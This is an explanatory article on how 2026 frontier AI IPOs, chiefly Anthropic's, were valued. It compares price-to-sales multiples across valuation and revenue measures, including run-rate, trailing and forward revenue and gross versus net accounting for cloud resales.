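# The valuation of frontier AI companies at IPO, and whether their revenue justifies it

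## What does it mean to value a company at its IPO?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held the largest IPO on record, at a price that valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, many times its annual revenue. Other frontier companies have listed or plan to, also at prices far above their revenue, and investors disagree sharply over whether these businesses can grow enough to justify those prices. To follow the disagreement, a reader needs to know how a company's first public price is set, what "valuation" means, and which measure of revenue people compare it with.

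These companies sell the use of their models. A subscription gives a person or an employee access to a chatbot for a fixed monthly fee. Software developers more often connect their own programs to the model and pay by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. In July 2026, list prices for a million tokens of output ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies. Companies also sell agents, in which the model plans a task, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again, often dozens of times. The model rereads the accumulated text on each pass, so an agent can use far more tokens than a chat does. PitchBook concluded that the price per token is almost useless for judging the cost of a task.

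Five companies matter most here. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells Claude mainly to businesses. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and in early 2026 drew roughly 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions and 40% from enterprise customers, according to another PitchBook (2026) note. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite-internet company, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, so its shareholders own an AI business along with several others. Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes text, speech and video models and consumer apps built on them. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and SpaceX listed in the United States in June. OpenAI has filed confidentially to list, according to StoneX's *AI Valuation Premiums Hit Wall Street's Oldest Profitability Test*, and has since moved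 the listing to 2027.

### From the first filing to the first trade

While a company is private, its valuation comes from funding rounds, in which a few investors negotiate a price for new shares. In Anthropic's last round, in May 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion. That figure was "post-money", meaning it included the $65 billion they had just invested.

A company can begin going public by confidentially sending a draft of its offering document to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it before competitors or investors see the accounts. Anthropic had taken this step by the start of June, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026).

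Next the company publishes a registration statement on Form S-1. It contains the prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts, business and risks. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University and publishes valuations of companies as they come to market, counted 416 pages in Anthropic's (*The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, 2026). When it filed on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The regulator, the SEC, does not set or endorse a price either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares, and has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

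The company gives a price range in a later amendment. Anthropic's was $70 to $78 a share, for 825 million shares. Managers then present the company to investors in a series of meetings and videos called the roadshow. The underwriters, the banks that run the sale, collect orders from funds, which say how many shares they want and how much they would pay. The orders are not yet binding, but together they show how demand falls as the price rises.

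With that information, the company and its underwriters negotiate a single offer price. Because it isn't set by auction, it can be above or below the price at which orders would exactly match the shares on sale. On 18 November, Anthropic settled on $83, above the top of its range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, read this as a sign of robust demand. The original offering would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range, and the final one came to $81 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration effective the same day, which gave legal permission to sell the shares.

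Trading opened on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. From the first trade onward, buyers and sellers set the price, and the company no longer has any control over it. Most people who buy on the first day therefore do not pay the offer price. The investors who pay that price, mostly large funds, are those whose orders the underwriters chose to fill.

By the time the sale closed a day later, the underwriters had used their full option to buy a further 147 million shares, 15% of the offering. Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price of $83 in a private sale alongside the IPO.

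### Which valuation, and which revenue

A share price alone doesn't show what a company is worth, because a company can divide itself into any number of shares. To value the whole company, investors multiply the share price by the number of shares, which they commonly count in two ways. Market capitalisation counts only the shares now outstanding, while fully diluted valuation also includes those that options, stock awards and convertible notes will create. If a company has 100 million shares outstanding at $50 each and has promised another 20 million to its staff, its market capitalisation is $5 billion and its fully diluted valuation is $6 billion.

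The larger figure is usually better for judging whether a price is justified, because the future shares will also have a claim on future profits. It is slightly too high, because option holders pay to turn their options into shares. Reporters often don't say which figure they mean. Krudy gave Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion without saying whether it was fully diluted, while Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, called the same figure fully diluted. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18 billion shares.

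Some analysts use enterprise value, which is the value of the shares plus debt minus cash, to separate the price of the business from the money in its bank account. Damodaran found $114 billion of cash in Anthropic's prospectus and expected the IPO to add about $100 billion. Subtracting both amounts from the $1.5 trillion value of the shares, before adding any debt, leaves about $1.3 trillion.

The price-to-sales multiple is a company's valuation divided by a year's revenue. That revenue can be measured in at least three ways, which give very different figures for a fast-growing company. Trailing revenue is the revenue recognised in the accounts over the last twelve months. Run-rate revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a recent quarter's multiplied by four. Forward revenue is a forecast for a future year. The table shows how the choice changes the multiple for a hypothetical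 company valued at $500 billion, whose monthly revenue has risen tenfold in a year to $2 billion.

| Denominator | How to get it | Revenue | Price-to-sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing | Sum of the last 12 months | $10 billion | 50 |
| Run-rate | Latest month × 12 | $24 billion | 21 |
| Forward | Forecast for next year | $50 billion | 10 |

All three multiples are correct, but a seller will prefer to quote the one based on forward revenue. Trailing revenue is the only figure the company has already earned in full, but it is out of date for a company like this because the business was much smaller for most of those twelve months. The run rate is more current but assumes that the next eleven months will match the latest one. Forward revenue includes expected growth, so the multiple is only as reliable as the forecast.

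The abbreviation ARR has two meanings, which adds to the confusion. *ARR Growth Metric* (Ratnatunga, 2025) uses it for annual recurring revenue, which a subscription business calculates by annualising its recurring monthly revenue. By 2026, according to *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World* by the newsletter writer OnlyCFO, people were also using it for annual run-rate revenue, which need not recur. Accounting standards govern neither version. Older software companies distinguished three quantities, as Fortune (2025) described: the value of signed contracts not yet active, ARR, and the revenue actually booked. Annual fees per user made the step from one to the next fairly predictable, but billing by metered tokens has no such convention.

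An IPO also tends to change which revenue figure investors use to value a company. The venture investor Tunguz (2020) noted that most investors in fast-growing listed software companies compare enterprise value with forward revenue, while those who buy into private companies use forward ARR. A multiple from Anthropic's private rounds is therefore directly comparable with one from the stock market only if both use the same kind of revenue. In August, *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) put a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion at 43 times sales, using the sales figure Anthropic had last disclosed, which came well before the prospectus.

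### Why investors use sales, and what the multiple leaves out

Shareholders' returns ultimately come from profit, so the more natural multiple is price-to-earnings, which is the valuation divided by a year's net profit. It often can't be used for a young company, because a loss makes it negative and meaningless, and a profit close to zero makes it absurdly large. Anthropic, for example, reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Damodaran explained that $72 billion of that was a non-cash charge for bondholders' right to convert their bonds into shares. Without this and other one-time charges, the operating loss was a little over $8 billion, and the company reported an operating profit for the most recent quarter. Revenue rose over the same months, but an earnings multiple would vary widely with the period and adjustments chosen.

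Low profit can also be partly a choice. A founder with a working product can serve the existing market and aim for profit, or spend heavily to grow first. Damodaran (2026), in *The Scaling and Profitability Trade off*, wrote that venture capitalists mostly favour scale, and that this preference has grown over two decades. When a company chooses scale, its current profit understates what it could earn if it stopped expanding, and outsiders cannot see by how much.

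The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, objects that sales multiples let investors forget about costs. He was criticizing a *Financial Times* calculator that values Anthropic by multiplying a revenue figure by a sales multiple, both entered by the reader. Baker supposes that annual costs and revenue are both $300 billion. At a multiple of 5, the calculator would value the company at $1.5 trillion even though it makes no profit.

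The objection is sound, and a short identity shows where the costs went:

price ÷ sales = (price ÷ earnings) × (earnings ÷ sales)

The last term is the net margin, the share of revenue left as profit after all costs. A sales multiple is the earnings multiple multiplied by this margin. Take a company valued at $200 billion with sales of $10 billion, or 20 times sales. If its net margin is 20%, it earns $2 billion and investors are paying 100 times earnings. If its margin is 40%, it earns $4 billion and the same price is 50 times earnings. The difference between two companies at the same sales multiple can be much larger if one of them never reaches a decent margin.

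If the same company quadruples its sales to $40 billion while its price stays the same, that growth lowers its multiple to 5 times sales. At a 20% margin, that is 25 times earnings, a fairly ordinary figure for a large listed company. So a buyer who pays 20 times today's sales has to be right about both future revenue and future margin. Oren Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, built a calculator that makes both assumptions explicit. The user enters Anthropic's revenue in 2028, its profit margin, and the multiple investors will pay for each dollar of profit. The calculation is the identity above with the terms rearranged. In Baker's example the margin is zero, so Etzioni's method values the company at zero.

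### Valuing and pricing

A discounted cash flow valuation uses a forecast instead of a multiple. The analyst estimates the cash the company will have left for its investors in each future year, after all costs and investment, and divides each amount by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the yearly return investors demand for the risk. At 10%, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $39 today. The sum of these amounts is the value of the business. The later years are combined into a single "terminal value" that assumes steady growth, which makes up most of the total for a young company. A company can lose money for years and still be worth a great deal, but, as Damodaran tells students, its expected cash flows have to turn positive eventually. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the Oxford finance professor Ludovic Phalippou (2026) doubts that the method can work on a company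 whose main product is only a few years old, because the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. He joked that the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably comes down to whether perpetual growth is 3% or 3.5%. That change adds only about 8% to a terminal value at a 10% discount rate. Halving the forecast cash flows halves the value, and an error of that size would be modest in a forecast of an AI company's cash flows in the 2030s.

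Damodaran calls this valuing and distinguishes it from pricing. Valuing a company means working out what its expected cash flows are worth, while pricing it means looking at what others pay for similar companies. A buyer could value a flat by adding up the rent it will bring in after repairs, or price it by asking what the flat next door sold for. To price a company, an analyst picks comparable companies and a measure they share, such as revenue, works out what the market pays per unit of that measure, and applies that rate to the new company.

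During the internet boom of the late 1990s, the unit was often "eyeballs", the number of visitors to a website. In an October 2026 post covering metrics from eyeballs to annual run rates, Damodaran argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be "priced, rather than valued" for their IPOs, using "buzzy metrics" such as the run rate. Pricing takes minutes instead of weeks, and someone who plans to sell within a year has good reason to care what other buyers will pay. But it can only show whether a company is cheap or expensive relative to its peers, and if the market has mispriced the whole group, the new company will be mispriced too. Frontier AI companies also have hardly any peers, so it is tempting to anchor on the last private round. In *IPO Lessons for Public Market Investors*, Damodaran asked whether public investors should rely on those rounds at all, after a year in which many new listings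 had disappointed. Anthropic's offer price was about 55% above the price in its private round six months earlier.

Damodaran predicted that the market would price Anthropic, but he valued it himself. He arrived at $1.48 trillion, assuming that yearly revenue comes close to $1 trillion by 2036, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Three weeks later, the offer price was set at almost the same figure. The match supports the price less than it seems to, because reports of bankers' estimates between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion were already circulating when he published, and his own cases for 2036 revenue range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

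## How much did investors pay for each dollar of revenue?

Four companies that train frontier models sold shares to the public in 2026. Investors paid about 100 times revenue from roughly the year before the sale for the two Chinese companies, 95 times for SpaceX and 31 times for Anthropic. Anthropic had the lowest multiple even though its revenue was growing fastest. These figures count only shares outstanding for every company, which many news reports did not do.

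### The offerings

Zhipu went public first, on 8 January, at HK$116.20 a share. It raised about $560 million at a valuation of about $6.6 billion. MiniMax followed a day later at HK$165 a share, raising about $620 million at a valuation of about $6.5 billion. The accounts in their Hong Kong prospectuses imply revenue of about $65 million for Zhipu in the year to June 2025 and about $64 million for MiniMax in the year to September.

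On 11 June, SpaceX priced 555.56 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, a record at the time (Reuters, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Its 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, up about a third from 2024 (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic put the total at about $119.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriters bought and the private sale to seven technology companies.

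The headline valuations of Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) and SpaceX ($1.77 trillion) use different share counts. SpaceX's is based on its 13.08 billion outstanding shares, as Noor Trends noted, while Anthropic's is fully diluted, so it also includes options, restricted stock units (shares promised to staff) and other securities. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* calculates Anthropic's value both ways. In its prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale, worth $916 billion to $1.02 trillion at the price range of the time. The fully diluted value was about $1.3 trillion at the midpoint of that range. Anthropic then sold about 300 million more shares than that plan assumed, and at a higher price, so its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, which is the figure comparable to SpaceX's.

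OpenAI is still private. Its latest reported valuation, from early November, was $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its run-rate revenue at the end of that month was about $50 billion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

| Company | Sale | Share price | Raised | Valuation | Revenue | Price-to-sales |
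|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | IPO, January 2026 | HK$116.20 | $0.56 billion | $6.6 billion | $65 million, year to June 2025 | about 100 |
| MiniMax | IPO, January 2026 | HK$165 | $0.62 billion | $6.5 billion | $64 million, year to September 2025 | about 100 |
| SpaceX | IPO, June 2026 | $135 | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion | $18.7 billion, calendar 2025 | 95 |
| Anthropic | IPO, November 2026 | $83 | $81 billion, before extra shares | $1.1 trillion | $35 billion, year to September 2026 | 31 |
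| OpenAI | Private round, November 2026 | none public | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion run rate | 25 |

The first four rows use shares outstanding at the offer price. OpenAI publishes neither a share count nor full accounts, so its row uses a private valuation, which usually includes promised shares. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic is its fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion divided by its run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October. That ratio is about 19, so on this measure OpenAI's private investors paid more per dollar of revenue than buyers in Anthropic's IPO did.

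OpenAI's multiple is also the least certain in the table. At the start of October, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, reported a run rate near $70 billion and a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, or 20 times. Two months later, Forlini's figures, which came from anonymous sources via the *Wall Street Journal*, put the run rate at about $50 billion both then and at the end of September. The two accounts can't both be right about September if they measure the same thing. By December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The target valuation had fallen by about a tenth, but the multiple rose from 20 to 25 because the reported run rate fell by more.

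### Why SpaceX's multiple is a poor guide to AI

When SpaceX listed, a buyer at $135 a share paid 95 times its revenue, most of which had little to do with AI. Starlink, its satellite-internet service, brought in more than two-thirds of that revenue, according to Fortune. Rocket launches and a smaller AI business also contributed.

SpaceX's revenue mix changed within months. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, up 161% on a year earlier. The AI segment supplied $7.56 billion of that, nearly three times its $2.56 billion in the second quarter. Connectivity, which is mostly Starlink, brought in $5.25 billion and the space business $1.77 billion. If every quarter matched the third, SpaceX's annual revenue would be about $58 billion, and its valuation at the June offer price would be 30 times sales instead of 95.

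Even the AI segment mixes several sources of revenue, including the Grok models, the social network X, and computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Leasing out data centres has different margins from selling the use of a model and needs much more capital. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in that one quarter. Because Anthropic's rent is revenue for SpaceX, adding up the two companies' AI revenue would count some of the money from Anthropic's customers twice.

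To calculate a multiple for SpaceX's AI business alone, investors first have to estimate what its other businesses are worth, and the result depends almost entirely on that estimate. Starlink and the space business together had annualised revenue of about $28 billion in the third quarter, and the AI segment had about $30 billion. If Starlink and the space business are worth 10 times sales, or $280 billion, about $1.49 trillion of the IPO valuation is left for AI, which is 49 times its revenue. If they are worth 20 times sales, the AI multiple falls to 40, and if they are worth 40 times sales, it falls to 21. The share price alone can't show which estimate is right, because each SpaceX share is a stake in all of the businesses.

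### Anthropic's revenue by quarter

Anthropic is the better test, since nearly everything it sells is access to its models. The figures for the two latest quarters and for a year earlier come from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figure comes from Augment Pulse, which compiled it from press reports before the prospectus came out. It is consistent with the growth of about 144% that Nolan reported for the second quarter.

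| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | about $2 billion (estimate) | about 40% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.8 billion | about 140% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue was rising, so it almost certainly brought in more in the last quarter of 2025 than the previous quarter's $1.4 billion. The total should have been below $2.25 billion, which is a full quarter's revenue at a run rate of $9 billion, because the run rate passed that level only around January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Trailing revenue for the year to September 2026 therefore lies between $34.8 billion and $35.7 billion. The calculations below use an estimate of $35.4 billion.

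Almost half of the trailing revenue arrived in the last three months, so the company's average size over the year was about half what it was when investors were buying. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives $68 billion, but even this was out of date by the time of the IPO. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) put the run rate at roughly $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month.

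Because of that growth, Anthropic could raise its price and still become cheaper relative to its run rate, the revenue measure it prefers. In May, investors valued it at $965 billion, about 20 times its run rate, which had just passed $47 billion. The IPO price in November was about 55% higher, but the run rate had risen by about 72%, so the multiple fell to about 19.

### Six multiples for one company

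Anthropic's shares traded at $91.24 before the market opened on 20 November, the day after their first day of trading. *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, valued the company at about $1.7 trillion fully diluted and $1.2 trillion on shares outstanding. Anthropic has forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Dividing each valuation by this forecast and by the two revenue figures above gives six possible multiples.

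| Valuation at $91.24 | Trailing revenue, $35.4 billion | Third quarter × 4, $68 billion | 2028 forecast, $190–200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully diluted, $1.7 trillion | 48 | 25 | about 9 |
| Shares outstanding, $1.2 trillion | 34 | 18 | about 6 |

Forlini found that the shares were at about $120 on 4 December, 45% above the offer price. At that price every figure in the table is about a third higher.

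Using Anthropic's fully diluted valuation instead of its market capitalisation raises the price per dollar of revenue by about 40%, an unusually large difference. At a mature company such as Microsoft, the shares promised to staff add around 1% to the count, so analysts can use market capitalisation with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic has promised shares equal to more than a third of those outstanding. The fully diluted figure is better for judging whether the price is justified, but market capitalisation is the right one for ranking Anthropic against SpaceX or checking a table of the largest listed companies, because those rankings use shares outstanding.

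The choice of revenue figure matters more. Trailing revenue is suited to comparing Anthropic with other listed companies, because their published multiples mostly use it, but third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is a fairer measure of Anthropic's business at the time.

The 2028 figures indicate how much of the expected growth buyers have already paid for. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Reuters that at this valuation the growth plan was "largely priced in". The multiple of 6 is the least reliable number in the table because it compares revenue two years away with a valuation based on today's share count, and staff will have received many of their promised shares by 2028. Using the fully diluted count raises the multiple to 9, which still depends on a forecast that revenue will reach nearly three times the third-quarter pace.

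Press reports differ because reporters use different combinations of valuation and revenue, and some figures match none of them. Reuters described Anthropic's valuation as about 40 times the past twelve months' sales, but Reuters' own two valuations, divided by $35.4 billion of revenue, give multiples of 48 and 34. A multiple of 40 would imply a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, the fully diluted figure at the top of the price range a week earlier, so the multiple may date from then.

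The August multiple of 43 was a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion divided by May's run rate of $47 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*, compared it with a *Financial Times* figure of about 55 times revenue for two listed companies seen by investors as beneficiaries of AI, the software company Palantir and the cloud company Nebius. That comparison made $2 trillion look modest. But Anthropic's revenue for the year to June was only about $20 billion, and $2 trillion was about 100 times that. If the 55 was also based on trailing revenue, as such figures commonly are, Anthropic would have been nearly twice as expensive as Palantir rather than somewhat cheaper.

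One investor in the same article argued that a company growing as fast as Anthropic should trade at no less than 30 times revenue, which would make it "a $3 trillion company". Thirty times $47 billion is only $1.4 trillion, so the investor must have used revenue of about $100 billion, the low end of what Anthropic's backers expected its run rate to be by the end of 2026. At the IPO, the company's fully diluted valuation was close to 30 times the May figure.

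### Comparison with listed technology companies

The next table gives a benchmark, from before the 2026 listings, for what investors normally pay for large, profitable technology companies. It uses share prices at the end of 2025 and each company's published accounts for the twelve months to September or October of that year. Growth compares the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

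| Company | Market capitalisation | Trailing revenue | Price-to-sales | Growth | Net margin | Price-to-earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.5 trillion | $187 billion | 24 | 62% | 53% | 46 |
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion | $294 billion | 12 | 18% | 36% | 34 |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion | $385 billion | 10 | 16% | 32% | 31 |
| Palantir | $0.42 trillion | $3.9 billion | 109 | 63% | 28% | about 390 |

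Anthropic's fully diluted multiple of 48 is twice Nvidia's and about five times Alphabet's. Palantir's was far higher than any of these, although it had roughly halved by the time of the *Financial Times* comparison. The multiples in the table vary more than tenfold, so a buyer can find a listed company to support nearly any price.

Nvidia's sales multiple was about two and a half times Alphabet's, but most of that gap disappears when the two are compared on profit. Nvidia kept 53 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and Alphabet kept 32, so Nvidia's price per dollar of profit was only about one and a half times as high. Nvidia was also growing about four times as fast. A buyer couldn't judge from the sales multiple alone which was the better value, and might reasonably have thought Nvidia the cheaper of the two or worried that its high margins would attract competitors.

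### Growth and margin

To see how much growth matters, suppose a company's valuation stays where it is and its revenue grows at a steady yearly rate g. The number of years until a sales multiple M has come down to 10, about Alphabet's level, is

years = log(M ÷ 10) ÷ log(1 + g)

At the growth rates in the table, Nvidia would have needed less than two years and Palantir almost five. Anthropic, starting from 48, would need a little over two years if its revenue doubled every year, about four years at 50% growth and seven at 25%. Shareholders would earn nothing during that time, because these calculations hold the price constant.

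The right growth rate to use for Anthropic is unclear. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, and at that pace the multiple would fall to 10 in under eight months. But quarter-over-quarter growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%. Nolan noted that lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October, or about 14%, which suggests that growth was holding near the third-quarter pace.

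Fast growth in one quarter does little to guarantee growth in the next. OpenAI's revenue also grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, slightly faster than Anthropic's (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Its run rate then stayed flat for two months. At the end of September, an investor who knew only the two companies' latest growth rates would have had no reason to prefer either.

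OpenAI and Anthropic had very different operating margins. Landymore reported that OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. Its $50 billion run rate is about $12.5 billion a quarter, so it was losing roughly a dollar for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its $17 billion in revenue, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

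Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the charges for an employee donation programme. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, mainly because short-term computing capacity was expensive. At a 15% margin, a fully diluted valuation of 25 times annualised third-quarter revenue is about 167 times annualised adjusted operating profit. Investors paid a much lower multiple of profit for Nvidia at the end of 2025, even though its sales multiple was almost the same and its profit was measured after tax and all other costs.

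Using the adjusted margin with the smaller valuation lowers the result to about 118, but it twice leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which reduces existing owners' stake in the company. Adjusted profit doesn't include this pay as an expense, and market capitalisation leaves out most of the shares that staff have yet to receive.

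## What is counted as revenue, and how firm is it?

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the company recognised only $4.6 billion in revenue for that year. Both figures were accurate. The run rate was about $1 billion at the start of the year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), so most months brought in far less than December did.

### How far the run rate runs ahead

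The size of the gap depends on growth. If revenue grows at a steady compound rate and multiplies by F over a year, then

year-end run rate ÷ revenue for the year = F × ln F ÷ (F − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a company growing 20% a year the ratio is 1.1, so it hardly matters which figure investors use. If revenue doubles in a year the ratio is 1.4, and if it grows ninefold, as Anthropic's did, the ratio is about 2.5. Anthropic's actual ratio was 2.0 because its growth was fastest early in the year. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2025 but rose by only 48% between the third and fourth.

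Those growth rates come from subtracting the totals that Anthropic disclosed for different periods. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* and Sacra's *Anthropic* compile these totals. The same subtraction gives revenue of $2.04 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Revenue for the year to September 2026 was therefore $35.3 billion, very close to the $35.4 billion estimate used above.

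If growth stops, trailing revenue catches up with the run rate within a year. But when customers pay by usage, the run rate may be based on an unusual month. In May 2026, Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous claim from Axios that one company had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Willison pointed out that multiplying that bill by twelve adds $6 billion to the run rate. The company presumably set limits the next month, so its spending probably did not continue at that level.

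### Zitron's criticism, and what the accounts showed

Ed Zitron, a technology critic who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argued in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were leaking annualised revenue figures so that the press and investors would mistake them for a year's income. Annualised revenue also doesn't account for later cancellations or seasonal swings, such as students dropping ChatGPT over the summer, and nobody outside the companies knew how they calculated it. Within days, two news outlets had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $12 billion and $13 billion. Zitron suspected that OpenAI was counting everyone subscribed on a given day instead of adding up a month's sales.

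Zitron then used the leaked run rates to estimate the companies' actual revenue, assuming steady growth to fill in the missing months. He put Anthropic's at about $1.5 billion from January to July 2025. Anthropic's prospectus later showed $1.16 billion for the first half of that year and $1.38 billion for the third quarter, which puts the total to the end of July at around $1.6 billion. His estimate was close, which means the run rates behind it were sound.

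Zitron's forecasts did worse. Zitron dismissed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic might reach a run rate of $9 billion by the end of 2025, but Anthropic reached it. Zitron also thought Anthropic would pass $2 billion of revenue for the year, but it took in more than twice that. For OpenAI, Zitron calculated that its pace at the time would produce $11.9 billion in 2025 and doubted that the company could reach its own projection of $12.7 billion. Its audited revenue was $13.07 billion. Zitron obtained and published the audited accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

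Anthropic's accounts support the complaint that people confuse run rate with recognised revenue. In 2025, Zitron was still quoting a press figure of $918 million for the company's projected 2024 revenue. Anthropic recognised $386 million in 2024, and the press figure is much closer to its run rate at the end of that year, about $1 billion.

A sharper dispute began in March 2026, when Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that the company's revenue had exceeded $5 billion "to date". Anthropic had just announced a run rate of $19 billion. The flyingpenguin blog post *Where’s Ed* distinguished the run rate, which measures current pace, from lifetime revenue, which is a total, and concluded from the mismatch that Anthropic was overstating its revenue by 25–35%. In May, Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* added that the $4.8 billion then reported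 for the first quarter was hard to reconcile with either the court figure or the run rate.

The Reuters report that called the figures awkward also explained them, in a later passage that the Hacker News user SilverElfin quoted. The $5 billion covered revenue from 2023 to December 2025, so it left out the first months of 2026. The prospectus confirms this, as Anthropic recognised $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, a total of $5,012 million. The critics had taken "to date" to mean up to the day of the statement. By then the total was closer to $8 billion than to $5 billion, so on that reading Rao's figure was far too low.

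Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, $4.73 billion in its accounts, is also consistent with its reported run rates. These were $9 billion at the turn of the year, $14 billion on 12 February, $19 billion at the start of March and $30 billion in early April. If growth was steady between those dates, they imply revenue of roughly $4 billion to $5 billion for the quarter, depending on whether each run rate describes the day it was announced or the month before it.

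Anthropic's run rates have therefore held up as measurements. Willison had argued that they would, because the company published them in fundraising announcements, and a false number there would have meant lying to investors. OpenAI's run rates are harder to check. Its 2025 revenue is consistent with the run rates reported that year, but reporters gave two figures for September 2026, $50 billion and $70 billion, and no accounts have settled which is right.

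### A $100 sale that can count as $80

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider keeps part of what the customer pays. Suppose the customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20. An AI company that uses gross accounting records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. One that uses net accounting records $80 of revenue and no expense. The table adds illustrative costs.

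| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Provider's share, as a marketing expense | $20 | none |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 |
| Operating profit | $20 | $20 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Operating margin | 20% | 25% |

Profit is the same either way, but gross accounting increases reported revenue, which lowers the company's price-to-sales multiple and its operating margin. It can also raise the gross margin, because the provider's share counts as a marketing expense and not as a cost of providing the service.

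US accounting rules permit both methods, and the choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale and which only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said the test is largely which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. McKenna added that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and how they argue the case to the SEC.

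Anthropic considers itself the principal in sales through cloud providers, so it reports the full sale as revenue. It books the providers' shares as sales and marketing costs, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. This difference somewhat inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

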